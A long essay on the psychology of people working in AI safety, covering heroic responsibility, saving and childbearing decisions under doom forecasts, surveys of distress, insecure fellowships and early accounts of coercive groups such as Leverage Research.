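| Equal share of what the field achieves | 1 in 110,000 | 75,000 |
| Later recruits add less | 1 in 1.1 million | 7,500 |
| A replacement would do 80% as well | 1 in 5.5 million | 1,500 |
| 40% chance of doing equal harm | 1 in 27 million | 300 |

All these inputs are guesses, and different ones could give a result ten times larger or a negative one. The discounts also overlap a little, since an easily replaced worker is often one who joined late. Saving 300 lives would still be an excellent use of a career. But a well-paid donor could save as many by giving $30,000 a year to a malaria charity for forty years, and such donors don't usually feel responsible for the fate of the world.

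The table also doesn't show how unequal people's influence is. A student who uses the field's average to estimate their own influence will get too high a figure, because the average includes people such as the chief scientist of a leading AI company.

### Answerable for the outcome

Some people in the community would object to dividing the responsibility at all. According to the LessWrong entry *Heroic responsibility*, a person who takes on this responsibility must get the job done no matter what and may not pass any of it on to others. The idea comes from Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In chapter 75, Harry tells Hermione that reporting bullies to a teacher doesn't finish her job, and that neither following the rules nor trying her best is an excuse, because "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault."

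This is good advice for a witness who might otherwise assume somebody else has called an ambulance. Harry's example is similar, because the bullying is happening in one school and a determined student might be able to stop it. No individual can guarantee that the AI transition goes well, so someone who accepts no excuses will be at fault whatever they do. It is also odd for 1,100 people each to feel answerable for the whole outcome, since the same responsibility is then counted 1,100 times.

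In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, admits that she often feels as if saving the world is her job, and that she could do it "if I just hold tighter". She gets angry with herself when she can't make people see that they should stop building superintelligence. She writes that the feeling resembles compassion and duty but is really "a delusion of omnipotence". It is seductive because it implies that victory is possible, since if failure would be her fault, success must be within her power. Accepting that she never had control, on the other hand, is briefly excruciating.

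Her account explains how it can be flattering to take the blame for the end of the world. The person who takes it also assumes that they have enormous power.

*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a post from the rationalist community, criticises the idea on different grounds, arguing that it can serve bad ends as well as good ones. Its examples include Martin Luther King, who could have decided that he was just one minister in one church, and Osama bin Laden, who could have decided that leading a global jihad wasn't his job. The post also applies the term to people who found a movement to get more houses built and to neighbours who will do whatever it takes to block them. A commenter replied that people who act on their beliefs at least show moral strength, although they can be to blame for not checking whether they are right.

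The reply is fair, but this attitude makes checking difficult. Someone who is sure that everyone will die unless they act will see a cautious board or a colleague with doubts as an obstacle. Founders of rival AI companies could each decide that the world will be safer if they build powerful AI first. Some rationalists think this reasoning helped start the current race, though others doubt that the leaders of these companies care more about responsibility than power.

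### The pleasure of knowing

Many people also enjoy the discovery, so guilt and arithmetic can't explain the whole attraction. Rodriguez told Greenberg, the founder of the psychology website Clearer Thinking, that she had "a high" when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She felt she had learned something important and true, and that she had a big opportunity because so few others took it seriously. She also found the ideas themselves interesting, "almost like a good sci-fi novel". This was strange and awkward for her to admit, but therapists who treat people in the field had told her the experience was common.

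Greenberg wasn't surprised. He said that "special knowledge that's important to the fate of the world" is an incredibly attractive idea, and that people are drawn to special knowledge on many other subjects too. He also said the belief can give people something meaningful to work on and connect them to a community that shares it.

His explanation resembles significance quest theory, which the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues developed to explain why people join violent extremist groups. According to the theory, people need to matter and to be respected by others. Humiliation or failure can trigger this need, and so can a chance to become a hero. People then learn from a narrative which cause would satisfy the need, and a network of fellow believers confirms the narrative and honours those who serve the cause. Belief in the most important century can provide both the chance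 to be a hero and the narrative, and the AI safety community is the network. Mathematicians and programmers might also feel humiliated when they see AI do in an afternoon what took them years to learn.

The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence. The same three ingredients are present when someone becomes a nurse or joins a political party. The theory is most useful for explaining why some people come to accept violence, and nothing about Rodriguez's high suggests that she would. Her story also doesn't show how common the feeling is. Her therapists see only people who want therapy, and Greenberg was giving his own judgement. A proper test would measure how significant people feel before and after they join the field, and compare them with, say, new doctors and climate campaigners.

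Simple grandiosity is also hard to reconcile with Greenberg's own survey, in which 60% of respondents reported imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's position. Overestimating the importance of a job may lead people to underestimate themselves. If the job is worth 75,000 lives, doing it 1% worse than someone else would have loses 750 of them, so even small failings can seem monstrous. Elmore describes feeling "required-to-be-omnipotent-but-secretly-inadequate".

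Status matters too. Greenberg said that people may come to feel that their community gives credit to whoever works hardest or does the most good, and then compete over it, even past the point where anyone admires them for it. Rodriguez had told herself that she worked hard purely for impact, but on reflection she noticed that part of her wanted to be admired, and that she wanted her manager to think of her as a good student. This motive is common in most jobs and isn't shameful, but it is harder to notice when people explain their long hours as work for humanity's survival.

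### Whether to save for old age

A belief about the century can also change what people do with their lives, and pensions are the most quoted example. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes (2024) recalls meeting an AI alignment researcher at a London party in summer 2022. The researcher, who was cheerful about his work but not very hopeful, said nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. Tobes spent the next few weeks wondering whether to save less as well.

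This is one man's description of his colleagues, retold a year and a half later by someone who warns that their memory is "so so". Readers of the EA Forum copy of *No one in my org puts money in their pension* replied that they still saved. One joked that people who work on global catastrophes can think of their pension as a performance bonus. But in February 2024, just after Google announced its Gemini 1.5 model, another reader said they now regretted any money they had put into a pension.

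The decision whether to save or spend depends on the yearly chance that savings become useless, either because everyone is dead or because AI has made everyone so rich that nobody needs them. If that chance is 5% a year, the money still matters in 30 years with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21.5%. This risk favours spending the money now, but growth almost offsets it. At 5% a year after inflation, £1 becomes £4.32 in 30 years, and 21.5% of £4.32 is about 93p.

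| Yearly chance that savings become useless | Chance that they still matter in 30 years | Expected value of £1 saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | £3.20 |
| 2% | 55% | £2.36 |
| 5% | 21% | £0.93 |
| 10% | 4% | £0.18 |

If an employer matches the worker's contributions pound for pound, the figures in the last column double, and saving looks sensible even at 5%. A pound may also be worth more to an old person with no salary than to a young one with a good job. But someone who expects to die at 45 may reasonably want to spend the money on a long holiday, despite the expected growth.

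Saving therefore still makes sense for many people who are frightened of AI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thinks there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which is the top row of the table. A pension would be a bad investment for him only if he thought the danger was several times higher, or that AI was very likely to go well and make money pointless.

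In June 2023, Tobes asked roughly 70 people at an event on AI governance in London to put their forecasts on a wall chart. The largest group gave about a 25% chance of catastrophe and expected human-level AI in about 20 years. The second largest gave about 75% and expected it in seven years. Even the second group's forecast left about a one in four chance of reaching old age. One reader of Tobes's story made the related point that people with American retirement accounts will want the money if the world carries on much as it is now, and can take some of it out early if it doesn't.

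### Children and degrees

Someone who saves too little for a pension at 30 can save more at 40, but decisions about having children are harder to reverse. Rodriguez said that some people in her position have to decide whether to delay having children or not have them at all, "because maybe the next few years could be the most important ones" in their careers. Her reason is that the parents might be needed elsewhere, rather than that the children might die.

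The personal-impact calculation is at its most demanding when applied to having a child, and the answer varies hugely with the assumptions. Suppose the decisive period lasts five years and a parent would miss one of them. If the parent's work over those five years is worth 75,000 lives, the year off loses 15,000 of them, but if it is worth 300, the year off loses 60. Someone who puts off having a family because of the first figure is relying on assumptions that could easily be changed to produce the second. The decisive period may also come later than expected. Someone who waits from 32 to 37 because those years seem crucial may then think the same about the next five.

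*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes the opposite choice. Its writer had become convinced around 2022 that humanity would probably not survive the next decade or two, but became a parent anyway. The guide puts the chance that things go well at perhaps 3% or 5%. "I don't know that she even gets an adolescence," the writer says of their daughter. In a letter to the daughter, her mother wrote that they might not be able to offer her a good world but hoped to give her a good childhood.

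The writer compares this state of mind to living with someone who has a terminal illness, except that everyone has it. No treatment is known, but the writer might be able to find or even develop one by applying "heroic agency". The personal stake here combines the fear of losing a child, which any parent who believed the forecast would share, with the thought that the parent might be the one to save her. The two are easy to conflate in a claim about history.

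Tobes also tells the clearest story about someone's studies. In the spring of 2021, a doctoral student in machine learning told Tobes that he was frightened of AI and that nobody in his lab took it seriously, which made him feel lonely and "a bit crazy". Tobes wondered at the time whether lockdown was the real problem. A year later, the student had quit his doctorate and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him.

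He seems to have left because he was miserable among people who dismissed his fears. Tobes doesn't mention any plan to save the world instead, so his case is not quite an example of a student dropping out for the cause, though people who worry about that often have such cases in mind. One case also can't show how many others have left their studies. As with pensions, a forecast affects the decision less than people might expect. If qualifications had a 5% chance of becoming useless each year, a five-year doctorate would have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of still being worth having when it ends. A student who thinks the next two years will decide everything has a stronger reason to leave, provided they can do something useful in that time.

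### When the warning spread

In the field's early years, when only a few dozen people worked on the problem, they had good reason to feel needed. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, the pseudonymous Prometheus writes that they were "meant to enter AI and Alignment during the early days", because they like fields where almost nothing has been worked out. Prometheus felt too old to join now, but also felt as if they had been part of the field for more than ten years. This regret makes some sense under the doubling assumption, which implies that the second person to join was worth about a thousand times as much as somebody joining today.

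According to the post on the field's growth, the number of technical AI safety workers was increasing by 21% a year as of 2025, a rate that doubles it in less than four years. Unless the field's total effect grows as fast, each worker's equal share shrinks. If the field already has 3,000 workers, each one's share of the same one percentage point is 1 in 300,000, or about 27,000 lives.

The concern then spread far beyond specialists. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 and included senior executives.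 The letter now had more signatories than the 2025 estimate of full-time workers in the entire safety field. Signing a letter takes much less commitment than doing safety research, but the number of signatories makes it much harder for anyone to believe that they are among the few who have noticed the problem.

The letter is nearly the opposite of heroic responsibility. It argues that no company or country can easily slow down alone, because each faces intense pressure from competitors, so they need a way to do it together. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge here means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Without it, a thousand employees may each worry in private and do nothing because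 each thinks the others aren't worried.

Jacob Coxon's resignation six weeks later showed how much people were worrying in private. Coxon, 27, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

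Zeteo collected responses from other people in the industry. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, recalled that his day job had been thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" to raise humanity's chance of survival by 1%. No one can offer him that trade, and in the worked example it takes the whole field of 1,100 people their careers to achieve a 1% gain. Thomas wrote this to convince sceptics that the fear was sincere, but Zeteo still asked whether he and his colleagues would give up the money once Anthropic sold shares to the public.

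Coxon's posts got more attention than years of careful reports, which is evidence that one researcher can matter. But the posts didn't necessarily make the 100 million people they reached any safer, and they were persuasive partly because colleagues immediately backed them up. The first employee to say publicly what many are thinking may change the conversation, but later warnings are less valuable because they mostly show that more employees agree.

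By then the public was also worried about AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating among voters than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Voters were mostly anxious about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, and some people in AI safety have long feared that these concerns would push extinction off the agenda. They may be right, but a person who now says that AI could go badly wrong is agreeing with a large part of the electorate, and has lost most of the pleasure of special knowledge that Greenberg described.

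When many people share a belief, each has less reason to feel uniquely needed, but their work isn't necessarily less valuable. Politicians who have heard the warning need people who can draft a law or test a model, and these people may achieve more than someone working on the problem early and alone could. If the field triples from 1,100 to 3,300 people and wider support allows it to cut the risk by five percentage points instead of one, each person's equal share of the reduction rises from 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 66,000. Each worker would then do more good than before, despite being easier to replace.

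## How common is distress, and is the belief its cause?

Many people in AI safety are struggling, but it's hard to tell whether their beliefs are the cause. Someone who expects the next few years to decide whether humanity survives has an obvious reason to sleep badly, and so does a 26-year-old on a three-month contract who has just been turned down for a twelfth job. Many people in the field are in both positions.

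### Greenberg's survey

The most recent figures come from a 2026 survey by Greenberg's team. It covered people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and the growth of effective altruism, so its percentages don't describe AI safety alone. Rodriguez (2026) puts the total at about 80 respondents. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people quit partway through. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

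Respondents picked their difficulties from a list, and the median respondent picked six. The most common was trouble switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer people reported loneliness (32%), depression or hopelessness (29%), relationship trouble (28%) or fear of their own or other people's deaths (22%). Just over half (52%) said their difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

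Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez found it odd that so many people had thought of leaving when so few seemed to have either condition. Greenberg explained that these two diagnoses describe particular patterns of suffering, and that people can have a hard time without fitting either.

The percentages are probably too high for the field as a whole. Clearer Thinking invited readers of the EA Forum to take a survey "about the psychological challenges" of working on high-impact problems, and people without such challenges had little reason to spend fifteen minutes on it. If 30% of the people in these fields were burnt out, and they were three times as likely as everyone else to answer, they would make up 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, of the respondents, which is close to the 59% that Greenberg found. Clearer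 Thinking also invited people who had left the work, but those who left in the worst state may no longer read the forum, which would bias the percentages downward.

The survey also had no way to record that the work had helped. One question asked how difficult the work had been for people's mental health, on a scale that started at zero. A couple of respondents complained about this, saying hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems and that having something to do about it had largely cured it. Others wrote that their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem.

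### What the larger surveys found

A larger source, the 2022 EA Survey, is more positive. Most respondents said that effective altruism had a neutral or positive effect on their mental health. In its post *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism calls the survey the largest and most representative source available, but acknowledges that it probably misses people who left after bad experiences.

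David Moss of Rethink Priorities also compared groups in the 2022 data and found no significant difference in reported effects between people who focused on near-term causes and those who focused on longtermist ones. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the belief does damage. It is some evidence that the belief is not a heavy burden, because if it were, the longtermists should have reported worse effects.

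It is still a weak test. The survey asked about the effect of effective altruism, which includes making friends and finding a purpose. A longtermist in 2022 might also have been working on pandemics or expecting human-level AI in 2060. The survey team wrote that things may have changed since then, as concern about existential risk grew. A respondent who expected AI to transform the world in forty years may well feel differently now that the leading companies are talking about two or three years.

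Other surveys can't establish how common distress is. The *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* drew on 352 responses, but the organisers designed that survey to learn about members who struggle, not to count them. *Rethink Wellbeing's EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* is better designed to attract everyone, since its invitation is addressed to people who are "thriving, struggling, or somewhere in between". But it covers the whole EA movement, not just AI safety communities, and people still choose whether to answer.

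### What therapists hear

Therapists can describe what a problem is like, but they can't say how common it is because they only meet people who want therapy. Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They described clients who, after the early excitement, settle into a "chronic, low-grade emergency state" in which the body's alarm system never quite turns off. These clients keep checking the news and X, and they feel they can't slow down because there isn't much time left.

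After some years this can become a cycle of working as hard as possible, neglecting oneself, and then crashing. Some people grow hopeless as they discover how hard the problem is. Their friends and relatives may think they are alarmist or have joined a cult. The therapists also described clients who had lost touch with close friends in the community over disagreements about how soon superintelligence would arrive or whether it was acceptable to work for a company like OpenAI. Such disagreements can feel like accusations of helping to end the world, while in another job they might only be annoying.

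Greenberg suggested how the constant checking might sustain fear. He has a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. Repeated exposure should have cured the fear, but the friend studies the weather forecast before every flight and cancels if it isn't perfect, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who check obsessively. Greenberg thinks following every piece of AI news has a similar effect, and he guesses that at least 97% of the time the reader learns of no new danger. Rodriguez pointed out that flying really is safe, whereas existential risks are real dangers. But reading one more post about a new model doesn't make anyone safer, so the checking can keep the fear going even if the fear is justified.

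Rodriguez also said that her relentless guilt and cycles of sprinting come partly from a feeling that she is special and might be one of the few people who can make a difference. She called this "a bit of a saviour complex" and found it embarrassing to say aloud. When she thinks about it calmly, she believes that her part is modest and that a few extra hours this week won't decide anything.

Greenberg accepted the connection. People feel responsible only for things they can affect, so those who think they have unusual power will find more to feel guilty about. He likes to feel special too, and he thought wanting to be special could be useful if it encouraged people to try something ambitious. It can also get in the way, as when three people knock one another over because each wants to be the one to rescue a drowning child. But he doubted that specialness was the only source of her guilt,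 and said he wouldn't start there to reduce it. Some people feel guilty because they hold themselves to a standard, such as an 80-hour week, that they would never apply to anybody else.

### Six patterns from one practice

In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023), a psychotherapist who treats people in the field described six patterns they had noticed, using an invented character for each. The patterns relate to the belief in quite different ways.

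In some cases, the distress is hard to imagine without the belief. Alex works at a company that fights ageing. He decides that AI will either kill everyone or cure ageing anyway, so he quits, and he wonders whether he should bother to floss. Bella can't stand not knowing whether she has one year left or five, and her therapist makes her feel worse by treating the fear as irrational. Francesca, an academic, finds the arguments solid but keeps meeting eminent scientists who don't, and she starts to wonder if she is overreacting.

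Chang, who has a tattoo of a paperclip (a symbol of AI that pursues the wrong goal), feels lonely because he lives far from anyone who shares his interest and his family is only politely curious. Dmitry, a student, is working harder than he ever has and doesn't recognise that he is burning out. Chang and Dmitry let AI safety take over their lives because they believe it matters more than anything, but plenty of people have done the same for a start-up or a political campaign. Ezra's problem is mostly the job market. He has a good degree and bills to pay, but dozens of clever young people apply for each post and every organisation rejects him.

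A reader with no involvement in AI safety replied that they had all six problems and asked whether these were just common troubles in an AI safety setting. The psychotherapist conceded that the problems aren't unique to the field, but said they were far more common among clients who worked in it than among other clients. Greenberg's survey lacks such a comparison, but this one relies on a single therapist's memory of their own practice, and clients who work in AI safety may have chosen this therapist because they wanted to talk about AI.

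Another reply came from a parent who doesn't work on AI and sees no way to contribute. They learned how serious the danger might be only after their second child was born, and couldn't stop feeling responsible for the suffering they expected their children to face. This parent's distress can't be due to a contract, a manager or a rejected application, so the belief can evidently hurt people on its own, though a single comment can't show how often it does.

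### Sick leave at the AI Security Institute

On 22 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced AI models for the British government, had taken mental health leave or received professional counselling. 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), summarised the report for a Korean newspaper under a headline about developers taking sick leave and resigning one after another.

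Four people familiar with the situation gave the newspaper two reasons for the strain. Staff had to do intense rounds of testing before each new model came out, and they were watching the technology spread and improve faster than they had expected. Only the second reason is specific to AI, since repeated deadlines would exhaust people in any job.

The report is still useful because these employees had salaried government jobs, so the uncertainty of moving from one short fellowship to another doesn't explain their trouble, though long hours might. Nobody can tell whether "several" is a lot without knowing how many of the institute's staff took leave, or how many people do so in other parts of the civil service under similar pressure.

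### Is it any worse than a doctorate?

When the results of Greenberg's survey reached the EA Forum, Zsolt Kelly Bene, a commenter from outside the field, questioned whether the work was unusually harmful. People in AI safety are young, ambitious and competitive, and they have trouble stopping work at night. The same is true of doctoral students and postdocs, and their figures look much the same. The commenter thought it was partly true that people suffer because they feel responsible for the fate of the world, but noted that this explanation is also flattering. A less glamorous explanation is that AI safety has recreated a familiar kind of high-pressure workplace, with long hours and competition for status.

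The commenter had used an AI model to find the academic figures. Many of them measure something different from what Greenberg's survey measured.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Academia | What the academic figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off | 68% | 49% | Doctoral students who report a culture of long hours |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% | Australian doctoral students with frequent imposter thoughts |
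| Anxiety | 54% | 17% | Doctoral students with clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% | Berlin doctoral researchers who were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% | 24% | Doctoral students with clinically significant symptoms |
| Considered leaving | 45% | 51% | Postdocs who had considered it because of their mental health |

Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than scoring above a clinical threshold, so the numbers don't show that people in AI safety are three times as anxious as doctoral students. The 17% comes from a meta-analysis by Satinsky and colleagues (2021), which pooled nine studies with 15,626 students for anxiety and 16 studies with 23,469 students for depression. It should be compared with the number of Greenberg's respondents who seemed to have a clinical disorder, and he said there were very few.

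If Greenberg's sample is representative, people who work on AI safety may have better mental health than people who are writing dissertations. The comparison is uncertain because he gave no percentage and the studies of students may have used a lower threshold. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the belief is devastating, and so is the last row of the table. Greenberg's 45% is lower than the 51% from Nature's survey of about 7,600 postdocs, even though his figure includes people who had only considered cutting back and Nature's counts only those who had considered leaving.

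A second commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Academia is notorious for low pay, too many graduates and no job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy without those problems, the commenter argued, something else must be adding to their unhappiness, and the obvious candidate is daily contact with the possibility of catastrophe. The commenter compared this to the vicarious trauma of people who work with victims.

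The logic is sound, but it works only if people in AI safety really do have secure jobs.

### One fellowship after another

Temporary places appear to make up a large part of the AI safety field. According to figures from Zsolt Kelly Bene, organisers of the field's training programmes, which typically last between nine weeks and five months, expected to offer 2,000–2,500 research places and about 300 others in 2026. Organisations that identify themselves with AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, though the whole field was probably larger by a few thousand. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because one person can take several short places in a year.

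Training programmes are also hard to get into. MATS, one of the best-known for AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently 4–7%. Its co-director has said that many of those it rejects are capable researchers with no better option.

Winning a fellowship may only lead to another application. About three-quarters of MATS fellows now go on to an extension of six to twelve months. The programme followed one group of 18 people after the extension. Five months later, six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another at some point. About 80% of MATS alumni stay in AI safety, but some of them do so by moving between temporary posts.

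Some fellowships pay well, so the comparison with academia isn't exact. Job insecurity may be worse in AI safety, because a postdoc usually has a contract for a year or more, while a fellow may have to find the next grant within months. But nobody has published a count of how many people in the field have permanent jobs. The first commenter may have been thinking of fellows and the second of salaried employees.

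People who have to prove themselves to a new committee every few months, against equally good applicants, will naturally wonder whether they belong. That is enough to explain why 60% of respondents feel like imposters, without any theory about the next century.

The stakes could still make an ordinary pressure worse. A senior programme manager told an organiser who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a Bay Area office where people from many AI safety organisations work, that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours. The manager thought this was because people whose job might prevent extinction always have another reason to keep going. The organiser described one participant in a summer residency there who arrived already well connected in AI safety, burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone didn't seem to explain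 it. The participant already found it hard to separate work from life, and in the Bay Area people talk about AI with colleagues at lunch, with housemates in the evening and with guests at parties.

Greenberg, who lives in New York, noticed the same thing on visits to the Bay Area, where he sometimes couldn't find a conversation about anything else. Being unable to get away from the subject is a third possible cause of distress, separate from the belief and the job market. Someone with a secure job and a moderate view of the danger could still find it exhausting.

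### Zookeepers

Work can demand a lot from people who find it meaningful, even when nobody thinks the future of humanity is at stake. For *The Call of the Wild* (2009), the management researchers Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson interviewed some zookeepers, then surveyed 982 at 157 zoos. Zookeepers tend to be well educated and badly paid, and many volunteer before they can get a job.

Bunderson and Thompson found that deeply meaningful work had both benefits and drawbacks for zookeepers. Many keepers described caring for animals as a calling, something they were meant to do because of their talents and character. Those with a stronger sense of calling identified more closely with their occupation and found their work more meaningful and important. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty and to give up pay, free time and comfort for it. And they held their zoo to a higher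 standard, which can strain relations with management.

People in AI safety also report finding great meaning in their jobs, work through weekends and sometimes resign because an employer has betrayed the mission. If zookeepers do all this for animals, a belief about the most important century isn't needed to explain it. But the study measured meaning and sacrifice, and people can sacrifice a great deal without being distressed. It also surveyed people only once, so it can't rule out that those who had already given up a lot came to see their work as a calling in order to justify the sacrifice.

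A calling can also affect who stays in a crowded profession. Shoshana Dobrow and Daniel Heller followed 450 young musicians for eleven years, starting in high school. Those who felt a stronger calling to music rated their own ability more highly and were more likely to pursue it professionally, regardless of how good they were. If the same happens in AI safety, the two main explanations for distress partly overlap, because the belief would cause distress through the job market rather than through fear. An ordinary programmer who fails to get into a programme three times will probably take a job somewhere else, but someone who thinks these years will decide everything may apply a fourth time, using up their savings and increasing the competition for everyone else.

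Weakening the belief would then have a drawback too. One EA Forum reader pointed out that the conviction that makes people anxious also makes them change careers and work hard. People who cared less might feel better but do their work less well.

### Can anyone tell the causes apart?

The belief can't be the whole explanation, because doctoral students who don't hold it have many of the same troubles, and because fear of death, which the belief should affect most directly, came last among the difficulties Greenberg mentioned. The job market can't be the whole explanation either, because the parent with two children wasn't looking for a job, and some respondents were anxious before they entered the field and felt better once they were in it.

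The doctoral student who confided in Tobes felt much better after leaving his laboratory, even though his forecast stayed the same. Being alone with the belief seems to have been worse for him than the belief itself. One case doesn't prove much, though, and he may have felt better partly because he also left behind the pressures of a doctorate.

People may also have been prone to distress before they joined these communities. Greenberg says he has always had a "worrier brain" and would have it whatever he worked on. The Centre for Effective Altruism's team suggests that conscientious people who think a lot about the world's problems might otherwise be gloomy about climate change or refugees. Mood can also affect the forecast. Hopelessness is a symptom of depression, so depression may lead a researcher to give a higher probability of doom. A survey that found more distress among the most pessimistic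 people therefore wouldn't show whether the pessimism or the distress came first.

Greenberg may already have the data for a modest test. His respondents include people who work on animal welfare, where the suffering is vast and immediate but nobody expects the work to decide whether humanity survives. If the belief about AI is especially harmful, the AI group should be more distressed than the animal welfare group. But a study with 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap only if it were at least about 30 percentage points, and the true gap is probably smaller.

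A better study would choose people at random from lists instead of issuing an open invitation. Researchers could ask the main organisations for their staff lists and the fellowships for their applicant lists, and describe the project to participants as a study of working life. They would use the same clinical questionnaires as the studies of doctoral students, and add questions about hours, contracts, past mental health and how likely participants think a catastrophe is. Machine-learning engineers of the same age who work on ordinary products would make a good comparison group, since they have similar skills and could lose their jobs to the same technology.

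Fellowship admissions are close to a natural experiment. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably equally able and equally worried about AI, but only those above it get a place. Researchers could follow both groups for a year or two. If the accepted applicants became much less distressed than the rejected ones, this would point to insecurity and exclusion as causes. If both groups stayed equally distressed, getting a place would matter less than whatever they had in common. Results from the first few weeks would be weak evidence, because rejection itself hurts for a while.

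Isolating the belief's effect is harder, because nobody can randomly assign people to think that the world may end. The best substitute is to question the same people every month and see whether their mood changes after their forecasts do. Stable traits, such as a tendency to worry, can't explain these changes, and the timing gives some clue about whether the forecast or the mood changed first. Model releases would provide many chances to observe such changes. Researchers would have to account for the extra work that a release brings, especially at places like the AI Security Institute, where staff work late in the same week that they get the frightening news.

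Relatives and old friends could also describe what these people were like before they heard of AI safety. The organiser at Constellation is planning to interview people in the field and, where possible, those close to them. Interviews with a couple of dozen people won't show what percentage are distressed, but they may show whether someone's distress is new or was always there.

Getting reliable percentages would take a much larger sample. If 24% of a comparison group had symptoms of depression and the true figure in AI safety were 34%, a study would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AI safety group alone would need about four times as many people as answered Greenberg's whole survey.

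## Has the belief led to breakdowns, coercive groups or violence?

Some people in and around these communities have had psychotic breakdowns, a few small groups have become coercive, and authorities have linked six deaths to one group. Far more people believe that AI may determine the future and have not been harmed in these ways, so the belief can't be the whole cause. It may still have made matters worse for people who were isolated, taking drugs or already unwell.

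### Losing the reasons for ordinary things

Most of the trouble is much milder than a breakdown. Anna Salamon's *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020) draws on twelve years of conversations with a few hundred people who were coming to take seriously the idea that AI might transform everything. Salamon, who helped run the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches workshops on clearer thinking, guessed that the experience was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some people no longer knew whether they could buy a hot cocoa when the money might do something important. Others couldn't enjoy sitting on a beach with their friends and a guitar. People gave up mathematics they had studied for fun, stopped learning anything from their jobs, or wondered whether honesty still mattered when so much was at stake.

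Salamon's explanation is that people often hold sensible beliefs for reasons that don't survive a change of worldview. Someone may have learned that God is the reason to get out of bed and care about friends. If they stop believing in God, both are still worth doing, but they have to work out why and may feel lost in the meantime. Similarly, someone who rests at weekends because everybody does may find that reason weak once they think humanity's survival is at stake. Salamon thinks better reasons exist, and that many of the reasons for honesty get stronger as the stakes rise, but that people need time to find them.

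Salamon also blamed some of CFAR's own teaching. Its workshops encouraged people to question their feelings of distaste, make their goals more consistent, and stop doing things merely because it was their job. The habits these workshops challenged can keep people from thinking about AI at all, but they also protect people from persuasive nonsense and from giving up everything for a single goal. She worried that by weakening them, CFAR was disabling part of an "epistemic immune system".

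In the comments, Kaj Sotala reported having had most of these troubles but explained them differently. Sotala had felt the same guilt and worthlessness whenever a suicidal friend clung to Sotala for help, so AI only seemed to be a new reason for old feelings. Sotala suspected that the community attracts people who already feel this way, because it seems to offer a method for becoming good enough. If so, comparing believers with other people would exaggerate the harm the belief does.

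Many people recover. For about six months, one commenter began every meeting by listing ten or fifteen topics and working out which would be most useful to discuss. This put many people off, but the commenter now considers the whole experience strongly positive. Another, who had felt duty-bound to take a job they disliked, recovered by reading D. H. Lawrence's *Women in Love* and deciding that life was too short to be miserable.

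### Demons at Leverage Research

Leverage Research, a San Francisco Bay Area organisation led by Geoff Anders, had a plan to save the world, and its staff studied psychology partly to improve themselves enough to carry it out. Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of her time there in October 2021. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) quotes much of it. A supervisor told Curzi that Anders might be the best philosopher ever, "better than Kant". Trainers did intimate psychological work, which they called debugging, on people they also lived with or made funding decisions about.

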